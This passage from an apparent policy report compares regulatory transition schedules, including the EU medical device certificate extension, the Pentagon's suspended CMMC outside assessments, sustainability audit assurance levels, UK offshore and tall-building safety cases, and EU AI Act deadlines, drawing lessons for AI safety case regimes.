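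The device also had to keep meeting the old safety rules, and its design and purpose could not change significantly. The limit on changes gave manufacturers who wanted to improve a product a reason to get the new certificate early. It may also have delayed some improvements for patients.

The table uses surveys of certifiers reported in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). All figures are running totals.

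| End of | Applications | Signed contracts | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10,818 | 7,970 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 20,424 | 12,324 | 6,978 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 15,363 | 8,900 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 17,729 | 10,497 |
| February 2025 | 28,489 | 18,476 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 20,698 | 18,010 |

Manufacturers responded to the dates. Applications rose by 5,563 in the four months that included the May deadline, the largest such rise in the surveys. Certifiers signed about 5,400 contracts between February and October 2024 but fewer than 750 in the next four months.

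The totals overstate the progress of the transition. About 9,700 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, and only a little over half of the certificates were first-time ones. The totals also cannot be compared directly with the 21,000 old certificates, because one application can lead to several certificates and some manufacturers have dropped products.

### What each scheme asked for

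| | Train control | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time with conditions | Up to two years | About three and a half or four and a half years |
| Work required first | Equipment, spectrum, training and first operation | Quality system, application and signed contract |
| Who granted the time | The regulator, which had to approve a railroad that met the criteria | Nobody; it followed automatically, but a certifier had to sign |
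| Binding in the meantime | Existing safety rules and the railroad's own schedule, backed by fines | Old safety rules, plus the new rules on monitoring products, reporting incidents and registration |

Neither scheme let officials extend the deadline just because firms were unready, as the SEC had done by changing a line in its own rules. The US regulator did give New Mexico's commuter railroad a temporary exception, and European national authorities could exempt individual devices, but these exceptions were too narrow for an industry to count on.

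Railroads had to do most of the physical work before they got their last two years, whereas device makers only had to get started and had no further milestones between September 2024 and the final date. The lack of milestones may already be slowing the work. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) reports that members of the certifiers' association issued about 4,800 certificates under the regulation in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025, although applications still far outnumbered certificates. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that certifiers have cut staff because they had less work. Manufacturers with two or three years left are probably in no hurry, and if many of them leave the remaining work until 2027, certifiers could face the same queue again.

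The EU set better requirements for the waiting period. Manufacturers had to follow the new rules on tracking and reporting problems with their products even while the old certificates were valid. Regulators could therefore learn which old devices were causing harm before certifiers had reviewed them all.

### When the delay is not the firm's fault

Many firms were late for reasons they could not control. European authorities took an average of 842 days to approve a certifier, and manufacturers could not speed that up. A strict deadline cannot make a firm complete a step that depends on somebody else. It also gives the government a good reason to extend the deadline, and firms that never tried to meet it then get the extension too.

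The shortage was only part of the problem. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 certifiers said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. As reasons for refusing applications, certifiers cited incomplete paperwork 131 times and their own lack of resources 30 times. They also cited products outside their approved scope 156 times, which could reflect manufacturers' mistakes or a lack of certifiers for those types of product. A lack of capacity would also cause delays more than refusals. Where both the quality system and the product needed a certificate, about two in five certifiers took longer than 18 months.

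The 2023 extension dealt with this fairly well because it mainly required steps a manufacturer could take without waiting for anyone. The exception was the contract, which the certifier had to sign. Certifiers signed about 65 percent of contracts within two months of an application, but about 18 percent took more than three months. A manufacturer that applied on the last day had four months to get a signed contract, so a slow certifier could have made it lose the extension. Most manufacturers could have avoided that risk by applying earlier.

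Railroads also depended on others. MTA (2020), New York's transit authority, blamed late software and the pandemic for problems on its two commuter railroads, but both were operating the system by December 2020. They could cope with the delays partly because the 2018 criteria had required them to finish installing equipment two years earlier.

Setting deadlines for whoever is causing the delay would also help. New EU rules cover certifiers' price quotations and timelines, but they do not apply to contracts signed before 25 February 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). Manufacturers relying on the extension had to sign theirs by September 2024, so the rules will not help those with the most pressing deadlines. An AI developer waiting for one of a few qualified safety case reviewers could have the same problem.

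The European Commission now wants to change the requirements as well as the dates. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) calls the repeated extensions "only a short-term solution". It would end the five-year limit on certificates, accept a wider range of clinical evidence and give certifiers a smaller role for low- and medium-risk devices. The Commission expects the changes to save more than €3 billion a year.

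The proposal would also let manufacturers keep selling some old "orphan" devices, which serve small groups of patients, after the extension ends. An expert panel would have to confirm that each device qualified. This is a narrow form of grandfathering, and the case for it is strong where a manufacturer would otherwise withdraw a device that nobody else makes.

By June 2026, national governments broadly supported the plan, but several were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament was due to vote in December. Until the law is final, a manufacturer with a 2028 deadline has a new reason to wait, since it may need less evidence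 by then.

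## Staging the proof: from self-assessment to independent audit

European device makers faced stricter safety requirements and stricter checks at the same time. The Pentagon, the European Union and California each planned schedules that make the checks stricter while keeping a firm's duties almost the same. In 2026 the Pentagon suspended the step that would have brought in outside assessors, and the EU abolished its plan for deeper audits of sustainability reports. California plans deeper audits from 2030, but it has already let companies skip the lighter ones in the first year.

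### Limited and reasonable assurance

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its 200 sites emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, a figure its staff compile from fuel invoices and electricity bills. An auditor can check that figure at either of two standard levels.

For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, such as how staff collected the data, and checks whether the total fits last year's figure and the amount the factories produced. If output rose by 10 percent while emissions fell by 20 percent, the auditor asks why and looks further if the answer is unconvincing. Otherwise the work can largely stop there. The auditor then reports finding nothing to suggest the figure is seriously wrong.

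For reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests the company's controls and checks samples of the underlying records. If head office is supposed to review each site's figures, the auditor looks for signs that the reviews took place and caught mistakes. The auditor pulls invoices, recalculates emissions from them and visits some sites. The auditor then gives a positive opinion that the figure is fairly stated, with the same level of confidence as an ordinary audit of a company's accounts.

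The extra work finds different errors. If a site has left the same boiler out of its figures every year, comparing annual totals won't reveal the omission, but a site visit might. Larger samples are also more likely to include an error. If staff entered 5 percent of invoices wrongly, a random sample of 10 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one bad entry, and a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance.

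International standards also let the work behind limited assurance range from slightly more than a formality to almost as much as reasonable assurance requires, so two companies with the same kind of certificate may have had very different audits. Self-assessment ranks below both levels and involves no checks by anyone outside the company.

### What the Pentagon's contractors said about themselves

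Defense contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive government data that is not secret) have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards since 2017. For the first eight years, the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own claims of compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The reports were unreliable. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the requirements. A 2022 review found violations at all 10 research contractors it examined. The sample is small and a violation can be minor, but the result gives little reason to trust other contractors' reports.

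A company's self-assessment can differ widely from an outside assessment. In 2021 MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself a score of 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. The next year a consultant it had hired put the score at −142. MORSE did not correct its official score until 2023, after investigators had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a post by the security firm Hive Systems, points out that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even if no breach occurs.

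### Four phases, one of them in force

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program (CMMC) sorts contracts into three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information and requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements. Some Level 2 contractors may assess themselves every three years, but those with defense-related information need a certificate from an accredited outside firm. Level 3 covers the most sensitive of this information. Government assessors check compliance at this level, and contractors must meet 24 additional requirements, so both the assessment and the rule become stricter.

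| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment | In force |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Certification by outside firms for many Level 2 contracts | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | All of this in every covered contract | Suspended |

On July 13, 2026, about four months before Phase II was due to begin, the Pentagon suspended it and all later milestones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that the Pentagon also told contracting officers to remove outside and government assessment requirements from existing contracts and current invitations to bid. The suspension has no end date. Another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026), says that contractors will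 need no such assessment "unless and until" the department brings the requirement back or imposes a new one.

A task force had 60 days to review the program. By the end of October it had outlined options, including clearer guidance for assessors, more time to fix certain gaps and a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had approved none of them and set no new date, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarizes reporting by Federal News Network.

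### Too few assessors

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said there were not enough assessors to do the work by November (Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026)). GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, though most would never need an outside certificate.

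With 633 assessors, the program's second year looks demanding but possible, while later years look much harder. For the second year, which was due to start with Phase II, the Pentagon had forecast about 2,600 outside assessments: 673 for medium and large companies and 1,926 for small ones. That is about 28 for each assessment firm. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies, most of them small, would eventually need an outside certificate. Certificates last three years, so assessors would have to complete about 25,500 assessments a year. If they worked in pairs, 633 assessors would make 316 teams, and each team would have to complete about 80 a year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who estimate that the program needs thousands of assessors.

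Demand also exceeded the forecast. CSIS reports that large contractors were requiring Level 2 of small suppliers whose work did not involve sensitive data, in case it did later. Some Pentagon offices were requiring outside assessments in invitations to bid months before Phase II. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group that supports the pause, argues that the shortage was raising the price of certification.

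In March 2026 the GAO found that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not keep up. Officials replied that the number of assessors was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement where necessary. The GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the whole program. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and suspended Phase II four months later.

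The government controlled some of the supply, because an assessment firm must pass a government assessment before it can start work. In December 2025, another 14 firms were waiting for theirs, and a further 14 had passed but were not yet authorized. The suspension will probably make the shortage worse, because few people will pay for training as assessors without knowing when anyone will need them. If the Pentagon restarts Phase II, it may face the same shortage and have the same reason to postpone it.

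### Whether the cost justified the pause

The official case for the suspension is mainly about small businesses. According to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026), Davies's memorandum called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessors and the rest to preparation and staff time.

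The Small Business Administration's estimate is much higher because it includes the cost of meeting the requirements. It is about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). By this estimate, removing the outside check saves about a third of the cost. Most of the rest pays for security that these contractors have been required to have for years. If a company finds the program ruinous because it never installed the required protections, that is a weak argument against checking.

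The responses the Pentagon collected are consistent with this. Hive Systems reports that contractors often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and that some complained about assessment fees. Clearer labeling of sensitive data would help with several of these problems, and it wouldn't require changing the outside assessments. Still, more than half of the respondents supported the pause, Davies said.

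Davies also argues that an assessment shows only how secure a company was on one day, while attackers keep adapting (Harper (2026), *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). This is a fair criticism of any periodic audit, and it would support continuous monitoring by someone outside the company. It does not support the current arrangement, because a Level 2 self-assessment is also a one-day check, which the company does itself every three years.

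Those who defend outside checks have interests too. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, told the Pentagon that there was "absolutely no substitute" for outside checks. *Reforming CMMC RFI*, a submission by the assessment firm Redspin, is more moderate and would keep independent checks only for certain types of data and contract. That seems the best option, because it would concentrate scarce assessors where a leak would do the most damage.

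Many contractors are still preparing for certification. In a Redspin survey, most respondents were working toward it or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells assessments and its respondents may be unusually committed, so the result is weak evidence about the thousands of smaller suppliers. In two other industry surveys, contractors grew more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it fell behind (Kovacs 2026, *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). The firms behind those surveys also sell compliance services, but outside assessments are meant to catch that kind of mismatch.

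### The EU drops reasonable assurance

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to report on their emissions, their workforce and their other effects on society and the environment. The European Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies. Each would need limited assurance on its report from the first year. The first group published reports in 2025.

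Reasonable assurance was to come later, subject to a readiness trigger. The directive told the Commission to study whether it was feasible for auditors and companies and, if it was, to adopt standards by October 2028 and set the date on which the higher level would apply. There was no final deadline for the change, so a finding that companies were not ready would have left limited assurance in place indefinitely.

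The EU never conducted the study. In February 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package that removed its power to require reasonable assurance, partly to reassure companies that their audit costs would not rise later. The final directive, adopted in February 2026, kept that change and restricted reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. The 2025 proposal would have exempted about 80 percent of the companies covered, and the final thresholds exempted more.

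These two changes fit together badly, because the best argument against reasonable assurance is its cost to smaller companies, and those companies no longer have to report at all. A company with a turnover above €450 million can usually afford a deeper audit, and auditors would have had far fewer companies to check. Legislators could have kept the second step for this smaller group, or at least kept the study. Instead, they made the decision permanent before anyone had gathered the evidence meant to inform it, as Congress did when it exempted small American companies from auditor attestation.

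### California's date of 2030

California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state. From 2026 they must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, with limited assurance at first and reasonable assurance from 2030. From 2027 they must also report emissions from suppliers and customers, which need only limited assurance, starting in 2030.

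The legislature wrote the 2030 date into the statute, so it does not depend on a finding by the regulator and is more secure than the European plan. When lawmakers amended SB 253 in 2024, they gave the regulator more time to write its rules but did not change the assurance dates.

The first step has slipped, though. The California Air Resources Board announced in December 2024 that it would not penalize companies for incomplete first reports if they had made a good-faith effort. It later set August 10, 2026 as the first deadline and did not require assurance for that round. Companies will therefore have at most three rounds of limited assurance before 2030 instead of four. The US Chamber of Commerce has also challenged the law. In November 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a companion law on climate risk reports but let SB 253 go ahead.

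### Why the second step is easy to drop

Dropping an audit weakens a rule less visibly than raising a pollution limit from 0.5 to 3 milligrams, because the requirement itself stays the same. The Pentagon's announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), stresses that the suspension "does not eliminate the requirement for companies to protect federal data". That is true, and it makes the decision easy to defend, but the Pentagon created the audit program because contractors were not meeting that requirement.

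As with audits of financial controls, the cost is easier to see than the benefits. Removing the audit also removes the best source of evidence that it was needed. If a contractor with weak security loses weapons data, the loss may go unnoticed for years, and the contractor will have a self-assessment in which it rated everything as in order. The most vocal supporters of audits are the people who profit from them, which makes the case for them easy to dismiss.

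The lighter check also reduces the pressure for the deeper one, even though lawmakers introduced it as preparation. A European company with limited assurance can print the auditor's report beside its emissions figures, and many readers will not notice the difference between "nothing came to our attention" and a positive opinion. Customers who see a signed statement have little reason to demand a better one.

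Companies have also paid for the early steps by the time the later one comes up for debate, and they can fairly say that they are complying with the law. In 2026, opponents of the later step could argue that sustainability reports already had auditors, without having to argue that the reports should go unaudited.

### The case for stopping at limited assurance

Some rules do not need to move from limited to reasonable assurance. Suppose one company in ten has a serious error in its report, limited assurance catches 40 percent of these errors, and reasonable assurance catches 90 percent. Reasonable assurance would then catch one more error for every 20 companies audited. If it costs $100,000 more per company, each extra error caught costs $2 million. That would be too much to pay to correct a misstated emissions total that few people rely on, but worth paying to prevent the theft of a missile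 design.

These numbers are invented, but the comparison holds more generally. Much sustainability data consists of estimates, especially for suppliers' emissions. An auditor can test a fuel invoice thoroughly, but testing cannot make a supplier's guess accurate, and a positive opinion could give readers too much confidence in it. California's plan allows for this by requiring reasonable assurance only for the figures a company can measure itself. Limited assurance also makes companies organize their records before an outsider arrives, which may be a large part of the benefit.

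This argument works better for Europe than for the Pentagon. Europe still requires a check by an independent auditor, though it gave up a deeper one. Most of the contractors due for certification in Phase II have no independent check apart from occasional government assessments, and their self-assessments have a poor record. Lawsuits over false certifications deter some lying, but they depend on somebody finding out, and they do nothing about a company that sincerely overrates its own security. The argument is weaker still for advanced AI, where the harm from a missed error in a safety case could far exceed the cost of any audit.

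## How safety case laws brought in existing oil platforms and tall buildings

The Pentagon halted its outside assessments partly because it had too few assessors. Britain's offshore safety regulator faced a similar shortage in the early 1990s, when the government decided that every oil and gas installation in British waters, old or new, would need a safety case accepted by the regulator. Companies had to submit their cases by a set date, and two years after that date nobody could operate without an accepted one. The regulator finished on time. England's regulator for tall residential buildings began a similar exercise in 2024 with about 13,000 buildings, and by July 2026 it had largely stopped calling for new applications.

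### Piper Alpha and the two dates

On 6 July 1988, a new shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, tried to restart a pump. Nobody had told them that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. An explosion followed, the fire ruptured a gas pipeline from a neighbouring platform, and 167 people died. Some had gathered in the living quarters, where nobody organised an evacuation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994).

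Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all. The main one was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation and get the regulator to accept it. The government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated workplaces on land.

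Some critics objected that formal acceptance went further than the rules for hazardous sites on land, whose owners only had to give the regulator certain information. Tony Barrell, the head of HSE's new offshore division, replied in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it would be inconsistent to make companies demonstrate that they were safe and then not judge the demonstration.

The regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit a safety case and could operate without an accepted one until 30 November 1995. After that, operating without an accepted case was an offence, so existing platforms got time to comply but no permanent exemption. Barrell said that the two years between those deadlines were "to allow us time to carry out the assessments" and were not a grace period for late submissions.

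The industry knew both dates early. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* reported them before the regulator had published a draft of the rules. Companies volunteered six projects for trial safety cases, and Amerada Hess submitted one for a floating production vessel in January 1992, ten months before ministers made the regulations.

HSE used the time to recruit. Its offshore division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the budget for offshore safety from £13 million to £35 million over four years. The Pentagon, by contrast, treated the supply of assessors as outside its control.

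Most companies still waited until late in the period to submit their cases. Knott (1993), in *Experiences of U.K. safety changes*, reported on 20 September that HSE had received cases for less than a quarter of installations, with ten weeks to go. All 216 arrived by the deadline, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), although the trade press reported that one from Norway came a day late. Each case took thousands of hours to write and cost about £1 million. Shell's North Sea company had to produce 29, each 300 to 400 pages long.

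### What the first cases lacked

Many of the first cases contained clerical errors, Barrell said. Some were missing pages or whole sections, and some companies had submitted a case that none of their representatives had approved. HSE and the industry chose 61 cases for HSE to start with, including at least one from every operator. This let each company use the comments on its first case to improve its others, and let HSE's staff practise on a range of installations.

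Reviewers put their concerns in written "issue notes" that the company had to answer. By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 about problems that the company had to solve before its case could be accepted, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. They asked one owner whether a drilling crew could reach the lifeboats during a fire, and the owner agreed to shield the route from heat. Another owner had not shown that the risks to its crew were tolerable, so it withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

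In a sample of notes that HSE analysed, about 10 percent led to a tangible safety improvement, such as an engineering change, and the rest led to a clearer argument or more information. HSE argued that the prospect of a review may have improved safety as much as the review itself, because companies looked for problems and proposed remedies before submitting their cases. Shell's experience supports this, as it expected to spend about £20 million per installation on work it had identified while writing its cases.

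HSE's reviews ran late. By the end of March 1995, eight months before the final date, it had finished 92 of the 118 it had planned to finish by then. Baily (1996), in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, reported that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the final date and refused none. About 60 percent of the acceptances therefore came in the last eight months. A deadline that could close platforms also puts pressure on the regulator, and HSE may have accepted some cases that it would have sent back with more time.

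Operators could not complete every upgrade by November 1995, so HSE accepted many safety cases on the basis of an improvement programme. In these cases, operators committed to finishing the equipment or the analysis later. The commitments were legally binding because failing to comply with an accepted case was an offence.

Oil companies were cutting costs, and by 1996 they were reconsidering promised measures that had looked worthwhile a year or two earlier. Some proposed other ways to reach the same goal, so inspectors had to assess these alternatives while checking that companies made the remaining upgrades. Baily, an HSE official, also saw a temptation to treat acceptance of a safety case as the end of the project. Consultants had written much of the material and left once HSE accepted it, and platform workers often found the documents hard to connect with their jobs.

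### Whether the platforms became safer

HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the estimated risks on 13 installations before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell by roughly 70 percent, from 4 a year to about 1.2. These figures are the operators' own forecasts, and HSE picked the 13 because their safety cases contained enough data.

The regulations do not account for all of the safety improvements. By late 1991, before the regulations existed, companies had already moved 150 emergency shutdown valves to safer positions. Nine of the 21 companies that researchers surveyed for HSE said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others named the Cullen report instead.

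Three platforms that started up in the 1970s accounted for 82 percent of the predicted reduction. On one of them, the estimated chance that a worker would die in a given year fell from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 1,200. Their owners were also rebuilding them for commercial reasons. Even so, if the law had grandfathered existing installations, as the Clean Air Act did with coal plants, it would have exempted the platforms where safety could improve most.

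By the end of 1995, companies had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on the safety case rules, near the low end of HSE's forecast. But when HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found that companies often maintained safety equipment poorly, even though each installation needed an accepted safety case. Regular inspections have to follow the first review, even when the safety case is good.

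### Calling in tall buildings

In June 2017 a fire spread through the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Building Safety Act 2022 made owners and managers of tall residential buildings in England responsible for controlling the risks of fire and structural failure. These duties apply to occupied buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes.

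The person or company responsible for an existing building first had to register it by October 2023. Their duty to assess its risks and write a safety case report became enforceable in January 2024. The last step is to apply for a building assessment certificate. They can do this only when the Building Safety Regulator, which began as part of HSE and is now a separate body, directs them to, and they then have 28 days to apply.

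Offshore operators had to send HSE their full safety cases by a single date. Building owners also had to register by a single date, but they hand over the safety case report only when the regulator asks for it. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that the regulator had about 13,000 registered buildings and was asking for their reports over five years.

The Building Safety Regulator started in April 2024, according to its *Building Assessment Certificates* (2024). The order below comes from its later guide, *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings*, and from a June 2025 bulletin that added two groups (Building Safety Regulator, 2025).

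| When | Buildings |
|---|---|
| First groups | Over 50 metres with more than 11 homes |
| | Any with the type of combustible cladding used on Grenfell Tower |
| | Concrete-panel blocks from 1956 to 1973 with a gas supply and uncertain reinforcement |
| Added in June 2025 | 30 to 50 metres with more than 11 homes |
| | 18 to 30 metres with more than 378 homes |
| Planned next, in this order | 18 to 30 metres with 52 to 377 homes |
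| | 18 to 30 metres with 25 to 51 homes |
| | All remaining buildings |

Concrete-panel blocks come early in the schedule because a gas explosion in 1968 made part of one, Ronan Point in London, collapse. Height and number of homes are easy to check, and they indicate how many people a fire could trap. But these measures are crude, because a well-kept tower can be safer than a neglected seven-storey block. The regulator can call in any building out of turn.

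Three specialists, covering regulation, fire and structure, review each application, mostly on paper. According to the regulator's guide, this usually takes at least six months. In the first year the regulator directed more than 1,400 owners to apply, and issued its first certificate in January 2025.

By 1 December 2025 the regulator had received 1,838 applications, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Buildings* (2025). It had approved 166 and refused 448, nearly three-quarters of those it had decided, and 1,224 were still waiting. The average decision cost £23,084. In July 2026 a note from the law firm Mills & Reeve, *Building safety* (2026), put the refusal rate for the year so far at 66 percent and reported that assessments were taking twice as long as expected.

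To assess 13,000 buildings in five years, the regulator would have to decide about 217 cases a month. It made 614 decisions up to December 2025. Even if it made them all in the eleven months after it issued the first certificate, that is only about 56 a month. At that rate, it would need almost two years to decide the waiting applications and more than nineteen years to assess all 13,000 buildings.

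The regulator changed its approach in July 2026. Specification Online's *BSR introduces more targeted approach for higher-risk building assessments* (2026) reports that the regulator will work on pending applications first and call in new ones only when necessary. It is also considering faster reassessment for owners it has refused. Smaller buildings that residents manage themselves will get more time and support, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Building safety update* (2026).

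Owners' legal duties stay the same during the pause, which lasts until the regulator decides that it has agreed better procedures. The regulator has a good reason to stop and repair a process that refuses most applicants, but without a date for resuming, the buildings at the end of the queue could be deferred indefinitely.

### Why the offshore schedule finished

Numbers and resources explain part of the difference. HSE had to review about 220 cases from oil companies that could spend £1 million on each, and it had about one member of staff per case even before the regulations took effect. The Building Safety Regulator oversees about 60 times as many buildings, and some of the people responsible for them are residents who volunteered to run their own block. AI developers are few and well funded, so in this respect they are much more like the oil companies.

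HSE could accept an imperfect case if it came with a credible plan to fix its faults, but the Building Safety Regulator must refuse a certificate if the owner is not meeting the relevant duties. It may allow extra time for problems that the owner can fix promptly. Otherwise, the owner makes the changes and reapplies. If two-thirds of applications failed every time, the average building would need three assessments per certificate. Owners should do better on a second attempt, but a high refusal rate still adds a lot of work for a regulator that is already behind.

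A regulator that accepts a plan also risks the owner never carrying it out. Accepting plans works best where the regulator can punish owners who don't do what they promised, as HSE could.

HSE also had a stronger final sanction. An operator without an accepted case on 1 December 1995 had to stop operating, which would have cost it a lot of money. The threat was believable because every company had filed two years earlier, so HSE knew it would have to close a few installations at most. The Building Safety Regulator can take enforcement action against an owner, but it could hardly empty hundreds of towers because their managers had written poor reports. The regulator itself says that a refusal does not necessarily mean a building is unsafe. Its five-year target was also only a plan, which it could drop without a vote in Parliament.

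The order of review matters less than either of these, but the offshore method has an advantage. HSE first took at least one case from every operator, so it found common mistakes while companies still had time to correct them in their other cases. Starting with the most dangerous buildings protects more people sooner if the reviews are quick. If they take a year, the main effect is to fill the queue with the hardest cases. A regulator could combine the two methods by reviewing each owner's riskiest installation first.

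### The Nimrod criticism

Requiring early safety cases for things that already exist can produce documents that nobody uses. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft that entered service in 1969. In September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, and its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had presented its share of the work on that case as complete in 2004.

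Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in October 2009 that the people who wrote and approved the safety case had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. They had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. They had also rated the fire hazard as improbable in the part of the aircraft where the fire probably began. The Ministry of Defence's project team and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, let the work through without checking it properly.

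Haddon-Cave proposed shorter documents called "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later rejected risk cases. His criticism still applies to any law that gives owners a date by which to justify something they built long ago, because they have every reason to conclude that it is already fine. Some people in the offshore industry likewise complained of too much paperwork, and almost a quarter of the 1,102 workers surveyed for HSE thought that safety cases were instructions from the regulator.

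Barrell replied that preparing a case, and what the company does as a result, matter as much as the document. One manager told HSE's researchers that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". These are the views of a regulator and of a manager who had already paid for a case. But the improvements that companies found while writing their cases, and the money they spent on them, suggest that many took the work seriously.

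The Nimrod safety case also faced much weaker scrutiny. Offshore reviewers asked hundreds of questions, could refuse a case, and afterwards inspected each installation under a rolling three-year plan based partly on the commitments in its case. The Nimrod case marked many open hazards with a vague note that they needed further work, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft made sure the work was done. Early filing is therefore worth the paperwork if an outside reviewer reads the case soon and follows up on what it leaves open. By December 2025, England's building safety regulator had received no certificate application for about 11,000 of the country's registered tall buildings.

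## Compliance timetables in AI law, 2024 to 2026

The EU, unlike England's building safety regulator, wrote the dates for its AI Act into the law. Legislators still moved the most demanding deadline, through an amendment that took effect six days before it. Colorado postponed its AI law, then repealed it before it applied. State laws on the most capable AI models have stayed on schedule so far, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, starting in 2028.

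### The AI Act's original steps

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules were to start applying in four steps over the next three years. The table compares the dates of those steps with the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Original date | What starts | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, a duty to train staff, and bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Unchanged |
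| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, supervisory bodies, most rules on penalties | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models | Unchanged for new systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

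General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The product group covers AI in medical devices, lifts and other goods that already have safety rules. Providers of either kind of high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, provide for human oversight and assess whether it complies before they sell it.

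Providers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. That power took effect on schedule. Buhl and colleagues suggested a similar start for safety cases. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

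### Why the high-risk rules were late

A company may meet the high-risk requirements in its own way, but the safest route is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains that a company that follows one is presumed to have complied. Without a standard, a company selling recruitment software has to guess which accuracy tests a regulator will accept, and may have to redo the work later.

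The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these documents in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that date, probably for several reasons. Legislators did not finish the Act until 2024, so the committees began without a final text. The committees also work by consensus and rely heavily on experts lent by companies. For some requirements, such as human oversight, there were few agreed tests to write down.

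Governments were also late in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, according to the amendment's recitals, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission can write "common specifications" where standards are missing, but the recitals list those as late too.

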